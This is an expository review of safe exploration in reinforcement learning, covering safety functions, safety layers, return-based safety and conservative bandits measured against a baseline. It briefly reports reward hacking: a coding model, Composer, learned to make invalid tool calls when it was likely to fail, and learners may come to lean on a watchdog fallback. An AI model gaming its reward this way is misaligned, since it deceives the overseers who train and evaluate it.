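# Safe exploration on live systems: safety functions for single actions and performance limits relative to a baseline policy

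## Learning on a system already in use

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent or learner, improves its behaviour by trial and error. It acts, receives a numerical score for the result, and shifts towards behaviour that scores well. Some trials go badly, and safe exploration is the study of how to keep those within acceptable limits. It matters most when the agent learns on a live system, such as a machine, a clinic or an advertising auction, that has to keep working while the agent learns.

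Most of the field's famous successes avoided this difficulty by using simulators, where a bad action has no meaningful consequences, according to Ray, Achiam and Amodei in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics*, calls the researcher's position in a simulator "simulator omnipotence", since they can try any action and generate millions of runs at negligible cost. Where a good simulator exists, training in it is still the easy solution. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, trained whole-body movement for a humanoid robot in simulation and then ran the result on the physical robot with no further training.

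Many systems have no such simulator, and building one may not be feasible. A data centre's cooling plant is too complex to model properly, and a robot arm that must assemble arbitrary objects would need a new model for each object. Both examples come from *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning* (Dulac-Arnold, Mankowitz and Hester, 2019), a Google Research and DeepMind paper that describes nine obstacles to turning laboratory results into working deployments.

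### What a live system changes

The most basic difference in that paper is that a real system has no separate training environment. All the data come from the system itself, so exploratory actions "do not come for free", and the agent has to behave acceptably from the first day.

Data are also usually scarce. A single control step may last from an hour to several months, and in online advertising or drug therapy the reward may take months to arrive. Often only one copy of the system exists, which rules out the usual method of running hundreds of copies in parallel. Past logs help less than their size suggests, because a cautious controller visits few states and tries few alternatives in each state.

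The last difference, which helps the learner, is that human operators or an older program already run the system. Their way of acting is the baseline policy, which supplies the logs and sets a standard for performance. Dulac-Arnold and colleagues observe that system owners usually have a minimum level of performance in mind and often grant or refuse access based on the first learned policy. They therefore propose measuring a "warm start", which is how well a policy performs when it has learned only from the baseline policy's logs.

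Safety constraints are one of the nine entries in the paper's list. The paper points out that violations are rare in the logs of a well-run system, and that operators often take the constraints for granted and never write them down. A learner that learns from these logs may therefore find no evidence of what it must avoid. Many systems have a watchdog, a fallback controller that takes over when a limit is breached, but the paper advises against relying on it.

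A longer follow-up, *An empirical investigation of the challenges of real-world reinforcement learning* (2020), explains that advice by noting that a learner with no information about the constraints may settle on solutions that rely on the watchdog. The follow-up also moved learning from fixed logs from first place in the 2019 list to eighth, and put learning "on live systems from limited samples" first. Paduraru, Mankowitz and colleagues (2021) published the journal version as *Challenges of Real-World Reinforcement Learning*.

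The 2020 paper added experiments with two leading algorithms of the time, D4PG and DMPO, using simulators rather than live systems. The four simulated bodies ranged from a pole balanced on a cart to a walking humanoid. On all four tasks, DMPO lost more reward than D4PG before training settled, measured against the best final policy that either algorithm reached. A second test counted breaches of limits, such as those on the cart's position and acceleration. Tighter limits produced more breaches, which clustered at particular moments of an episode, as the cart swung back and forth. The learner in that test ignored the limits, so the counts describe ordinary training and are not evidence about any safety method.

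Two recent deployments give a better idea of real practice. *Reinforcement Learning for Controller Parameters in the Auto-Bidding System at Pinterest* (Zhou, Loh and colleagues, 2026) describes a learner that helps spend advertisers' budgets. Pinterest kept its existing controller, a feedback rule that raises or lowers bids according to the running error between results and target. Once a day, for each campaign, the learner picks a multiplier for each of two controller settings. Each multiplier can be 1 − α, 1 or 1 + α, where α is, for example, 0.2, so there are nine possible actions, all close to the production configuration. To keep learning, the company sets aside part of each campaign's traffic and budget, where it chooses among the nine actions at random. In a seven-day test against the old settings, the effective cost per click fell by 0.25% and revenue stayed flat. The narrow range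 of actions and the separate exploration budget protect advertisers, without a theoretical guarantee.

Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, has plenty of data from its autocomplete model, which handles over 400 million requests a day. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, reports that the company turns users' responses into rewards for its coding model, Composer, and releases a new version as often as every five hours, after running regression tests. Few operators can do this. *Safely Exploring Novel Actions in Recommender Systems via Deployment-Efficient Policy Learning* (2025) describes online learning as often infeasible, partly because of the cost of repeatedly updating a policy while it serves users. Even with Cursor's volume of data, programmers using the product receive a worse version when an update goes wrong and the tests miss it.

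### The basic concepts

The standard model for this kind of learning is the Markov decision process. At each step the learner observes a *state*, a description of the system's current condition, and picks an *action*. It then receives a *reward*, and the system moves to a new state with probabilities that depend only on the current state and the chosen action. A *policy* is a rule that assigns to each state an action, or a set of probabilities over actions. An *episode* is one complete run of the task in H steps, such as one patient's treatment or one user's session.

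Li, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints*, state the remaining definitions in their usual form. The *value* of a policy from state s at step h is the expected total reward from there to the end of the episode:

V(s) = E[ r_h + r_(h+1) + … + r_H ], given that the state at step h is s.

The *action value* is the same quantity when the learner first takes a particular action a and only then follows the policy:

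Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[ V(s′) ], where s′ is the state that comes next.

With Q, we can evaluate one unfamiliar action while holding everything after it fixed. V_b is the baseline's value from the start of an episode.

*Exploration* means taking an action for the sake of what it will reveal, even though another looks better on present evidence. Its price is *regret*, the reward lost during learning compared with the best possible policy. If V* is the value of that best policy and V_k the value of the policy used in episode k, then after K episodes

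regret = K · V* − (V_1 + V_2 + … + V_K).

Regret does not measure how losses are spread across episodes. A learner that loses a little in each of a thousand episodes can have the same regret as one that performs perfectly in 999 and disastrously in one.

The learner must estimate these values from a finite number of trials. A *confidence bound* expresses how far off an estimate could be. If a policy's estimated value is 10.5, with a margin of 2 either way at some high stated probability, its upper confidence bound is 12.5 and its lower one is 8.5. Efficient exploration relies on the upper bound, because an action with a high upper bound is either good or poorly understood, and trying it is worthwhile in both cases. Safety relies on the lower bound. If the owner insists on at least 9, a lower bound of 8.5 is not enough, but once more data have cut the margin to 1, the lower bound rises to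 9.5 and the policy qualifies. Margins are widest at the start and shrink slowly, which is a problem on a live system. In the guarantee that Mestres and colleagues derive for their algorithm, halving the permitted sampling error takes four times as many trial runs.

A *constrained Markov decision process* assigns each state and action a cost as well as a reward. The learner must maximise expected reward while keeping expected total cost within a set limit. For a delivery robot, the reward might be parcels delivered and the cost collisions.

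### What a definition of safe exploration must settle

Some safe reinforcement learning methods aim only for a safe final policy. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) sorts algorithms by whether safety holds during training or only after it converges, and many of the best-known methods in its table have no proof of safety at either stage. On a live system, the safety limit has to hold during training. The designer must still choose what to measure, over what span, and against which standard, whether the limit applies to the average or to actual outcomes, and what probability of failure to permit.

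**Reward or a separate cost.** Ray and colleagues argue for a cost separate from the reward. If designers instead fold safety into the reward as a penalty, they cannot check before training what size of penalty gives the safety they want. An agent learns unsafe behaviour if the penalty is too small and may learn nothing if it is too large. Ray and colleagues also reject definitions that call a learner safe when its total reward stays above a minimum, because they confuse doing the task well with avoiding harm. Li and colleagues use such a minimum and regard it as a special case of the constrained process. They are right, because if rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the cost of a step is defined as 1 minus its reward, the total expected cost over H steps is H minus the policy's value. A cost budget of H − F is therefore the same requirement as a minimum value of F.

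So the disagreement is about whether the reward measures the harm, and sometimes it does not. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer made an invalid tool call, and the model learned to make invalid calls when it was likely to fail, because discarded examples carried no penalty. A minimum on that reward would not have detected the problem. A separate cost can also measure harm badly, because someone has to specify it, and Ray and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that this only moves the specification problem elsewhere.

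**One action, one episode or the whole history.** A limit can apply to each step, to the total over an episode, or to the total over all episodes so far. The longer the span, the more room the learner has to offset losses with gains elsewhere. For costs that are never negative, Wachi and colleagues show that a budget for an episode is equivalent to limiting each step to whatever remains of the budget. With a budget of 3, for example, two steps that cost 1 each leave 1 for everything after. This equivalence does not hold for rewards measured against a baseline, because a later step can make up for an earlier loss. Going from episodes to the whole history is a bigger change, since good episodes can then offset bad ones. Li and colleagues object that an episode often has a physical meaning, such as one walk by a robot, and that a good average over many walks does not prevent damage in one of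 them.

**Absolute and relative limits.** An absolute limit is a fixed value, such as a maximum temperature. A relative limit lets the learner's performance fall at most a tolerance κ below the baseline's value V_b, which gives a floor F = V_b − κ. If the baseline's value never changes, the two kinds of limit are equivalent, and the algorithms of Li and colleagues take the floor as a given number without needing to know V_b. In an advertising market that changes from day to day, however, the old controller itself might fall below an absolute floor on a bad day, while a relative floor falls with the market. Pinterest made its rewards relative by dividing the change in a measure, such as cost per click, by that measure's level under the production settings in matched data.

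**Expected or realised outcome.** An expected cost is an average over all possible outcomes, so policies with quite different risks can have the same expected cost. Suppose one policy enters a dangerous state in 1% of episodes and stays there for ten steps, while another enters it in 10% of episodes for one step each time. Both average 0.1 dangerous steps per episode, but the second enters danger ten times as often. Mestres and colleagues therefore constrain the realised path by requiring that the system stay in its safe set for the whole episode with probability at least 1 − δ. A strict enough limit on expected cost can imply this constraint, but the two are not equivalent. The probability of ever entering a dangerous state cannot exceed the expected number of steps spent in one, so keeping that number below δ is sufficient, though often stricter than necessary.

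Papers use **δ, the permitted probability of failure**, in two different ways. In the constraint used by Mestres and colleagues, δ limits the probability that an episode leaves the safe set. A policy that leaves it in 1% of episodes satisfies δ = 0.01, however long it runs, and will leave it about ten times in a thousand episodes. For Li and colleagues, δ is the probability that errors in the learner's estimates break the guarantee. With probability at least 1 − δ, every policy the learner uses in all K episodes has a value of at least F. Even then, a single episode can earn far less than F, because value is an average. It also matters whether δ covers all of training or one decision at a time. The bound that Mestres and colleagues prove for training weakens with each update, so a failure probability of 0.001 per update leaves a guarantee of only 90% after a hundred updates. δ can be set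 to zero in theory, but Wachi and colleagues note that this usually increases safety and reduces reward.

### A two-step example

An example with two-step episodes shows how these definitions differ. The baseline earns 5 at each step, so V_b = 10. The owner accepts a tolerance of κ = 1, so the floor is F = 9. The learner may replace the baseline's first action with x, y or z, and the baseline then chooses the second action. The second reward still varies because the first action changes the state the baseline acts in.

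| First action | Reward at step 1 | Reward at step 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | 5 | 10 |
| x | 3 | 8 | 11 |
| y | 6 | 2 | 8 |
| z, with probability 0.98 | 6 | 6 | 12 |
| z, with probability 0.02 | 0 | none: the equipment breaks and the episode ends | 0 |

The mean total for z is 0.98 × 12 + 0.02 × 0 = 11.76. The broken equipment affects the reward only through that 0. The action values at the start of the episode are 10 for the baseline's own action, 11 for x, 8 for y and 11.76 for z. If these four first actions are the only ones available, V* is 11.76, and each episode spent on the baseline adds 1.76 to the regret.

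The learner does not have this table. It may have learned the baseline's row from years of logs, but it can fill in the other rows only by trying those actions or finding evidence about them elsewhere. The rare outcome of z is the hardest entry to discover. Even after fifty trials of z, the chance of having seen no breakage is 0.98^50, or about 36%.

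## Judging each action with a safety function

One way to protect a live system is to check every action before the learner takes it. Hans, Schneegaß and colleagues (2008), in *Safe Exploration for Reinforcement Learning*, developed such a check at Siemens for industrial plants, where a bad trial can break the equipment. A safety function rates each action, and a fallback policy returns the plant to a safe state when the learner has no action known to be safe.

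### Fatal, supercritical, critical and safe

A *transition* is one step of the process, consisting of a state, an action, the resulting reward and the next state. Hans and colleagues call a transition *fatal* if its reward is below a limit τ, which the designer sets at the level where damage begins.

| Term | A state has this label if | An action has this label if |
|---|---|---|
| Fatal | (the term does not apply to states) | it can cause a fatal transition |
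| Supercritical | no policy starting there can guarantee that a fatal transition never happens | it can lead to a supercritical state |
| Critical | it is not supercritical, but at least one available action is fatal or supercritical | it is neither fatal nor supercritical, but can lead to a critical state |
| Safe | it is neither critical nor supercritical | it is not fatal, supercritical or critical |

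"Can" here means with any probability above zero, so an action with a one-in-a-million chance of breaking the plant is fatal. In a supercritical state, damage may not have happened yet, but the learner can no longer be sure of avoiding it. In a critical state, the learner can still get out, though one wrong action may be ruinous. In a safe state, no available action leads to anything worse than a critical state.

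A policy is safe if it takes only safe actions in safe states, and if from every critical state it reaches a safe one in a finite number of steps without a fatal transition. Safe exploration requires that such a policy exists and that the learner starts in a safe state. The usual ways of exploring, such as picking a random action some fraction of the time, are not safe because a random action may be fatal.

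### A turbine past the point of no return

Hans and colleagues tested their method on a simplified gas turbine. Its state consists of a fuel level f, between 0 and 1, and a level of humming h, a vibration in the combustion chamber that can damage the turbine if it becomes too strong. At each step the learner lowers the fuel by 0.05, raises it by 0.05 or leaves it alone. The new fuel level then determines the new humming:

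new h = the larger of 2 · f · h and f/5.

The reward depends on the new values of both, and the limit is τ = −1:

reward = 4f² − ((h − f/5) / 5)².

More fuel means more power and more reward, but whenever fuel is above 0.5 the humming grows at every step.

Suppose an action brings the turbine to fuel 0.8 and humming 3. The reward is 2.56 − 0.32, or about 2.24, which is far above the limit. The learner then cuts fuel at every step:

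| Step | Fuel | Humming | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 0.80 | 3.00 | 2.24 |
| 1 | 0.75 | 4.50 | 1.49 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 6.30 | 0.44 |
| 3 | 0.65 | 8.19 | −0.91 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 9.83 | −2.33 |

The fourth cut is a fatal transition, and no other response to the state with fuel 0.8 and humming 3 would have avoided one. To lower the fuel to 0.60, the learner must pass through 0.75, 0.70 and 0.65. Each of these steps multiplies the humming by at least 1.3, and any pause adds another multiplication. If the fuel stays at 0.65 or higher, the humming keeps growing by at least 30% a step. The state was therefore already supercritical when the learner reached it.

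A check on immediate reward would have allowed the action that led to the doomed state. Raising the limit would not help much. At fuel 0.8, the turbine can still recover from a humming of up to about 1.99, and arriving at that level gives a reward of 2.43, which differs from the doomed state's reward by only about 0.2. A limit high enough to exclude the doomed state would also exclude steady running at fuel 0.5 with minimal humming, which is perfectly safe but earns a reward of just 1.

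Banning fuel levels above 0.5 would cap the reward at 1 per step, while the best policy averages 1.166. To reach that average, the turbine must sometimes run at fuel levels where the humming grows, so the learner must check several steps ahead.

### Estimating the lowest reward to come

The safety function of Hans and colleagues estimates the lowest reward that would occur if the learner took action a in state s and the fallback policy then took over. The learner may take the action only if this estimate is at least τ. With a fallback that keeps cutting fuel, the lowest reward after arriving at fuel 0.8 and humming 3 is about −3.6, which occurs when the fuel has fallen to 0.5. The action therefore fails the test despite its immediate reward of 2.24.

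Hans and colleagues accept that engineers can rarely write such a function in advance. Their learner collects examples during exploration, each pairing a state and an action with the lowest reward that followed under the fallback policy. It then fits a local quadratic function of fuel and humming to these examples and uses it to rate actions it has not tried.

The rating depends on the quality of the fallback policy, since a weak one will fail to rescue the plant from states that a better one could handle. On an existing plant, the fallback can be the old controller, provided it acts safely. For the turbine, Hans and colleagues used a simple rule that raises fuel when it is at 0.4 or below and cuts it otherwise. This rule is safe but performs poorly. By the simulation's formulas, it ends up alternating between 0.40 and 0.45 and earns a reward of about 0.73 per step.

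Where no safe controller exists, the learner has to learn a fallback policy from data. Ordinary reinforcement learning is unsuitable for this, because the policy with the highest total reward is not necessarily safe. It relies on the Bellman equation, which sets the value of an action equal to its immediate reward plus the value of the best action afterwards. Hans and colleagues replaced the sum with a minimum:

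Q_min(s, a) = min over s′ of { min[ r(s, a, s′), max over a′ of Q_min(s′, a′) ] }.

The innermost term is the highest minimum reward that the policy can still achieve from the next state s′. The lowest reward over the whole future is the smaller of that value and the present reward. The outer minimum takes the worst case over all possible next states. A policy that always picks the action with the highest Q_min therefore maximises the lowest reward to come.

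This equation has more than one solution. Any constant lower than every possible reward satisfies it, because the minimum then always equals the constant. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a related problem, which is that updates of this kind are not a contraction, so two different starting estimates need not move closer together as the updates repeat. Fisac and colleagues dealt with this in 2019 by adding a discount factor, which mixes a share of the current state's safety margin into every update. Roboticists now use the equation with a measure of distance from failure in place of the reward. *CrossSafe* (2026) gives it in that form and describes how a neural network called a safety critic can learn the solution when the system has too many variables for an exact calculation.

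### What the turbine learner found

Hans and colleagues advise against unrestricted exploration even with both components in place, so their learner explores the state space level by level. The starting state has level 0, and each new state that the learner reaches by exploring is one level above the state before it. A new state that it reaches while following the fallback policy gets the same level as the state before it. The learner tries every permitted action at one level before it moves to the next.

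One experiment used the simple fuel rule as the fallback policy, and the other used a fallback learned from 324 steps of a teacher's behaviour. Neither caused a fatal transition, and both covered large parts of the area that is safe to explore. The experiment with the learned fallback covered less because the teacher's record was short. The resulting policy was worse at recovering, so the safety function rejected actions earlier than necessary.

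Hans and colleagues then trained control policies on the data from each run. With dynamic programming, the average reward was 1.164 for the run with the fuel rule and 1.132 for the run with the learned fallback. Neural Fitted Q-Iteration, which generalises better to states missing from the data, reached the optimum of 1.166 in both cases. So an overcautious safety function reduced the area explored without necessarily making the final policy worse. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) has since proved that learning behind an ideal filter is as good in the long run as optimising directly under the safety constraints. An ideal filter stops every unsafe action and restricts the learner no more than necessary.

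The turbine is an easy case, with two variables and no randomness. Hans and colleagues left open how to handle systems with many variables, how well the version that groups similar states works when outcomes are random, and how to estimate the error of the safety function.

### Correcting an action instead of refusing it

The turbine learner can check its three actions one at a time, but a robot or cooling plant takes continuous settings, so there are infinitely many possible actions. *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces* (Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) therefore adds a *safety layer*, a short calculation between the policy and the machine that changes an unsafe action into the nearest safe one.

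The layer needs a measured quantity c, such as a temperature, that must stay at or below a limit C. It predicts the next value with a model that is linear in the action:

c(s′) ≈ c(s) + g(s) · a.

Here a is a vector with one number for each control, and g(s) is a vector of the same length that gives each control's effect on c in the current state. A small neural network computes g(s), so these effects can vary with the state in complicated ways. Training requires only records of single steps (state, action, next state). The records can come from any policy, so the method suits plants whose past operators followed no rule that anyone could write down.

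If the policy proposes an action μ, the layer looks for the action a that minimises ½‖a − μ‖² subject to c + g · a ≤ C. When μ already satisfies the constraint, nothing changes. Otherwise the nearest permitted action lies exactly on the boundary, where c + g · a = C, and the shortest path to the boundary runs along the direction of g. So a = μ − λg for some positive number λ. Putting this into the boundary equation gives c + g · μ − λ(g · g) = C, which is easy to solve for λ. Both cases together are

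a = μ − λg, with λ = max{ 0, (c + g · μ − C) / (g · g) }.

The numerator is the predicted overshoot. Suppose a room is at 24 degrees with a limit of 25, the two controls have effects g = (3, 4), and the policy outputs μ = (0.2, 0.3). The predicted temperature is 24 + 0.6 + 1.2 = 25.8, an overshoot of 0.8. Since g · g = 25, λ is 0.032 and the corrected action is (0.104, 0.172), which lowers the predicted temperature to 25 degrees.

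Dalal and colleagues tested the layer on four simulated tasks. In two, the learner set the velocity of a ball that had to follow a moving target without leaving a line segment or a cube. In the other two, it fired the thrusters of a spaceship that had to reach a target without touching the walls. For each task, they trained the linear model on 1,000 episodes of random actions and then trained a standard algorithm, DDPG, with the layer in place. They recorded no violations with ten random seeds per task.

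They compared the safety layer with *reward shaping*, in which the learner receives a penalty for coming near a boundary. They tried six widths for the penalty zone, and at every width a significant share of episodes ended in a violation. On the spaceship tasks, only the learner with the safety layer learned to reach the target. Every crash ended the episode, so the other learners rarely got far enough to find the reward.

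The zero covers only the training that came after the 1,000 random episodes, and those episodes ended either at a time limit or when the ball or ship crossed a boundary. Dalal and colleagues compare this cut-off to the watchdog on a real plant. Unexpectedly, when they collected the random data by repeating a single random action throughout each episode, the model's predictions became more accurate but the safety layer worked less well. Logs from a steady baseline policy may have the same weakness.

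The method also assumes that one step, or a few, is enough to correct a problem. Dalal and colleagues argue that this holds for many physical systems if the designer leaves some slack. In the ball tasks, for example, corrections began 0.1 from the boundary. Consequences take longer in the turbine, where the highest recoverable humming is about 2 at fuel 0.8 but about 7 at fuel 0.5. A single limit on humming would have to be low enough for the highest fuel level, so it would rule out most of the safe states at lower levels.

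*SafeRL-Kit* (2022), a toolkit for comparing safe learning methods in autonomous driving, uses the same formula but keeps training the linear model alongside the policy. As the policy improves, it will visit states that were rare in the original data, where the model may be wrong. Dalal and colleagues also tried continued training and saw no benefit, but their tasks were small enough for random actions to cover well.

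### When several limits bind at once

The formula above is exact for one constraint. With several, Dalal and colleagues compute λ for each and apply only the correction with the largest λ, assuming that at most one constraint binds at a time. This is reasonable for a robot avoiding scattered obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest, but it can fail in a corner. If a proposed move would cross one wall by 5 centimetres and a second, perpendicular wall by 4, the correction prevents the first crossing but not the second. Dalal and colleagues report no trouble near corners in their own tasks, where the slack probably helped. They also suggest treating the distance to the nearest of several walls as one constraint, but they tried this only in the simplest task.

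Coker and Cui (2026), in *Exact-Safe MPPI*, compared two ways for a safety filter to enforce nine constraints on a simulated map. When the filter enforced only the most restrictive constraint at each moment, the vehicle violated safety limits and its controls switched rapidly back and forth. When it enforced all the nearly binding constraints together, they recorded no violations over four goals with 100 random seeds each. The filter knows the equations of motion, so errors in a learned model cannot explain these results.

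When a safety layer enforces all constraints together, sometimes no action satisfies them all. Sheebaelhamd, Zisis and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Deep Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems with Continuous Action Spaces*, extended the safety layer to three simulated agents that had to reach their targets without colliding. They replaced the formula with a numerical solver that handles all six collision constraints at once. There were no collisions in normal conditions. When they added random disturbances after every step, 56.7% of episodes included a situation with no permissible action. The layer could not correct the agents at those moments, and it prevented only 42% of the collisions that occurred without it.

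When no action satisfies every limit, a solver that can exceed limits at a high penalty still finds an action that breaks them by as little as possible. When some action does satisfy every limit, a large enough penalty gives the same answer as strict limits. In 8,000 training episodes with disturbances, this method reduced collisions by 98%, from about 195,000 with no safety layer to about 3,900. The reduction was almost the same when agents started in unsafe positions, but total reward was then lower, at −136 compared with −94 for agents with no safety layer.

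Soft limits do not always work this well. In *PoSafeNet* (2026), a simulated robot had to avoid three obstacles, and layers with strict limits often found no permissible action. Layers with soft limits took needlessly wide detours or passed the obstacles with less margin. The results depend on the penalty, which the designer has to choose. On a live system, the designer can instead hand control to the fallback policy when no action satisfies every limit, as Hans and colleagues do when their learner classifies no action as safe.

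### Being able to return

An action can end an experiment without doing any damage, as when a rover drives down into a crater and can't climb out. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, define safety in terms of being able to return. They point out that most exploration algorithms assume an *ergodic* environment, in which every state can be reached from every other. Few physical systems are ergodic, so a learner can't usually count on being able to undo its mistakes.

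Under Moldovan and Abbeel's rule, a person may recall the learner at a random moment T. An exploration policy is safe if some return policy would bring the learner from wherever it is at T back to its home state with probability at least p. This probability accounts for both chance events and the learner's uncertainty about how the environment works. (Moldovan and Abbeel write δ for p, although δ usually stands for a probability of failure.)

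Moldovan and Abbeel criticise Hans and colleagues for using only a best estimate of the environment and ignoring how uncertain that estimate is. For example, suppose the way home leads through a gate that is either always open or always locked, with equal probability. Averaging the two possibilities gives a gate that opens on half of all attempts. A learner that plans with this average will conclude that it can get home by trying often enough, but there is a 50% chance that it never will.

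They also argue that safety is a property of whole policies and that no list of safe actions can capture it. If an action has a 10% chance of stranding the learner and p is 0.8, one use is acceptable, but after three uses the chance of being able to return is 0.9³, or 73%, which is below p. A check that tolerates a small risk per action therefore also needs a limit on the total risk. The argument does not affect the definitions of Hans and colleagues, because repeating an action with no risk adds no risk.

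Deciding whether any policy satisfies the return rule is NP-hard, so no known method can do it efficiently in every case. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore enforce a stricter condition that is easier to compute. The planner uses the average model but subtracts a penalty for each uncertain move. If a move works with probability q given current knowledge, the penalty in their terrain model is 2q(1 − q), which is zero when the outcome is certain and largest at q = 0.5. The planner first finds the best return policy under these penalties, then the best exploration policy that keeps the chance of return high enough. The penalty was about twice what they needed in practice, so the method is overcautious.

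One experiment simulated a rover on a map of a real area of Mars measuring 2 kilometres by 1. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but could climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees. The experiment measured how much the rover reduced its uncertainty about the terrain over 15,000 steps.

| Required probability of return | Reduction in uncertainty (entropy) |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
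| 0.98 | 7,680 |
| 0.90 | 12,660 |
| 0.70 | 35,975 |

The rover without a return rule learned least because it soon got stuck in a crater. A rover that applied the rule to the average model, at the 0.98 level, did as badly. Safety therefore helped exploration here, but the best result came at a setting that accepts a 30% chance of losing the rover, a risk that someone with only one machine is unlikely to take.

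An agent needs to check for damage as well as for a way back. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) tested these checks together and separately on similar terrain. A rover that only avoided dangerous slopes soon reached a spot with no safe path to its next target. When it checked only for a way back, it treated every state as reachable, including the dangerous ones. With both checks, the rover explored more than 80% of the area it could safely reach.

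### Verdicts on the two-step example

In the two-step example, the baseline policy takes over after the first action. It is therefore the fallback, and Hans and colleagues' test applies directly. Let τ = 1, so any reward below 1 counts as damage.

| First action | Lowest possible reward | Test with τ = 1 | Mean total | Floor F = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 5 | allowed | 10 | met |
| x | 3 | allowed | 11 | met |
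| y | 2 | allowed | 8 | missed |
| z | 0 | refused | 11.76 | met |

The test rules out z, the action with the highest average, because a breakage is possible, and would do so even if the probability were one in a million. It allows y, which does no damage, although the owner loses 2 in every episode in which the learner uses it.

Raising τ to 2.5 would exclude y and keep x, but only because of the particular numbers in this example. An action that earned 4 at both steps would also total 8, and no value of τ could exclude it while allowing x, whose lowest reward is 3. To catch such losses, the learner needs a check on totals, such as one that compares an action's long-run value with the baseline's.

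### Where the safety function comes from

The table assumes that the learner knows the lowest reward for each action. One could object that it cannot know this, because a learner that already has the safety function is hardly exploring, and one that has to learn the function must cause the damage first. This objection is largely correct for z. Fifty trials may well pass without a breakage. The lowest recorded reward would then be 6, and a safety function learned from those trials would allow z.

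The objection is much weaker when danger builds up gradually. Humming, temperature and distance from a wall change measurably before anything breaks, so a learner can fit its safety function to readings from the harmless range and extrapolate. The turbine learner did this with no fatal transitions. The Mars rovers could assess a slope from a distance before driving onto it. Moldovan and Abbeel stress that safe exploration is usually possible only because of this kind of inference from known places to similar unknown ones.

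Extrapolation can still go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning in a Safety-Embedded MDP with Trajectory Optimization* (2023) trained a safety layer on a million random steps in a simulated pushing task, and the layer did no better than the paper's own method on either reward or safety cost. The paper attributes this to the difficulty of learning an accurate cost function. This is a single comparison on one task, made by researchers with a rival method, but a million random steps is far more than would be practical on most live systems.

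The remaining option is to use knowledge that the learner did not gather itself. In an earlier workshop paper with the same title, Moldovan and Abbeel describe a robot helicopter that would still land safely if its controls shut down, provided its speed, pitch and roll were within certain ranges. Experienced pilots can specify these ranges, so the learner does not have to crash the helicopter to find them. For an action like z, which breaks the equipment without warning, a manufacturer's limits or the failure records of other machines can supply the missing entry in the table.

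## Comparing total performance with the baseline over time

Total performance is easiest to compare with the baseline when no decision affects later ones. Researchers call this a *bandit problem*, after the slot machine. In each round, the learner picks one of several actions and receives a reward. *Conservative Bandits* (Wu, Shariff and colleagues, 2016) illustrates the problem with Zonlex, an invented company that earns money each time a visitor clicks on its landing page. The manager suspects that some other page would earn more than the one the company's engineers have refined over the years. But Zonlex needs cash and cannot afford to lose more than 10% of its current revenue at any point.

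Zonlex could test new pages on a fixed 10% of its visitors, much as Pinterest sets aside part of each campaign's traffic. Even if every test page earned nothing, the other visitors would bring in 90% of the usual revenue. Wu and colleagues object that finding the best page may take too long when the leading candidates are nearly equal, and that stopping early gives up the possible gain. They instead set a minimum for the running total of revenue, so the amount of testing can vary with how much has already been earned.

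### Saving up for exploration

The default action earns μ_0 on average, and there are K alternatives whose averages the learner does not know. Wu and colleagues require that, after every round t,

μ(1) + μ(2) + … + μ(t) ≥ (1 − α) · t · μ_0,

where μ(i) is the expected reward of the action that the learner takes in round i. The number α is the share of the baseline's total that the learner may lose, which is 0.1 for Zonlex.

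The *budget* is the left side minus the right side, and it must never be negative. Each default round adds αμ_0 to it, because the default action earns μ_0 while the requirement rises by (1 − α)μ_0. Any action that earns less than (1 − α)μ_0 reduces the budget. In Wu and colleagues' simulations, the default earns 0.5 and the four alternatives earn 0.6, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4. With α = 0.1, a default round adds 0.05 and a trial of a 0.4 action subtracts 0.05, so each default round offsets one such trial.

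The learner doesn't know these averages, so it has to plan with lower confidence bounds. Conservative UCB first finds the action with the highest upper confidence bound, as standard UCB does. It then calculates how low the budget could be after playing that action, using lower bounds for every past trial and the new one. If the result is zero or more, it plays the action. Otherwise, it plays the default.

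An untried action has a lower bound of 0, so the first trial in the simulated problem comes in round 10, when nine default rounds have earned 4.5 and the requirement is 0.9 × 10 × 0.5 = 4.5. Progress after that is slow. With the tighter of the two margins that Wu and colleagues propose, and at their settings, even the action that earns 0.6 has a lower bound of 0 for roughly its first fifty trials. Until then, the algorithm has to build up enough reward to meet the requirement even if the next trial earns nothing.

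Over n rounds, Conservative UCB has a regret of order

√(nKL) + KL / (αμ_0),

where L grows slowly with n. Ordinary UCB has the first term alone. Wu and colleagues compare this with BudgetFirst, a simpler scheme that plays the default until the budget would cover all the regret UCB might later incur. BudgetFirst multiplies the first term by about 1/(αμ_0), which is 20 in the simulated problem, whereas Conservative UCB only adds a term that matters less and less as n grows. They also prove that in the worst case no algorithm can avoid an extra cost of order K/(αμ_0). Not knowing μ_0 in advance makes little difference.

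A website usually knows something about each visitor, so the best page and the baseline's choice may change from one round to the next. *Conservative Contextual Linear Bandits* (Kazerouni, Ghavamzadeh and colleagues, 2016) extends the constraint to this case. The paper represents each combination of visitor and page as a list of numbers and assumes that the expected reward is a weighted sum of them, with unknown weights, so trying one page also gives information about similar pages. The algorithm tries a new action only if the running total would meet the constraint under the least favourable weights that still fit the data. The extra regret from this caution eventually stops growing.

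Kazerouni and colleagues imagine a manager who shuts the learner down once its losses pass a threshold, so the learner must keep its losses below that threshold until it becomes useful. In their simulation with 100 actions, the constrained learner never broke the limit in its first 1,000 rounds, while the unconstrained learner broke it in a significant share of those rounds, especially when α was small.

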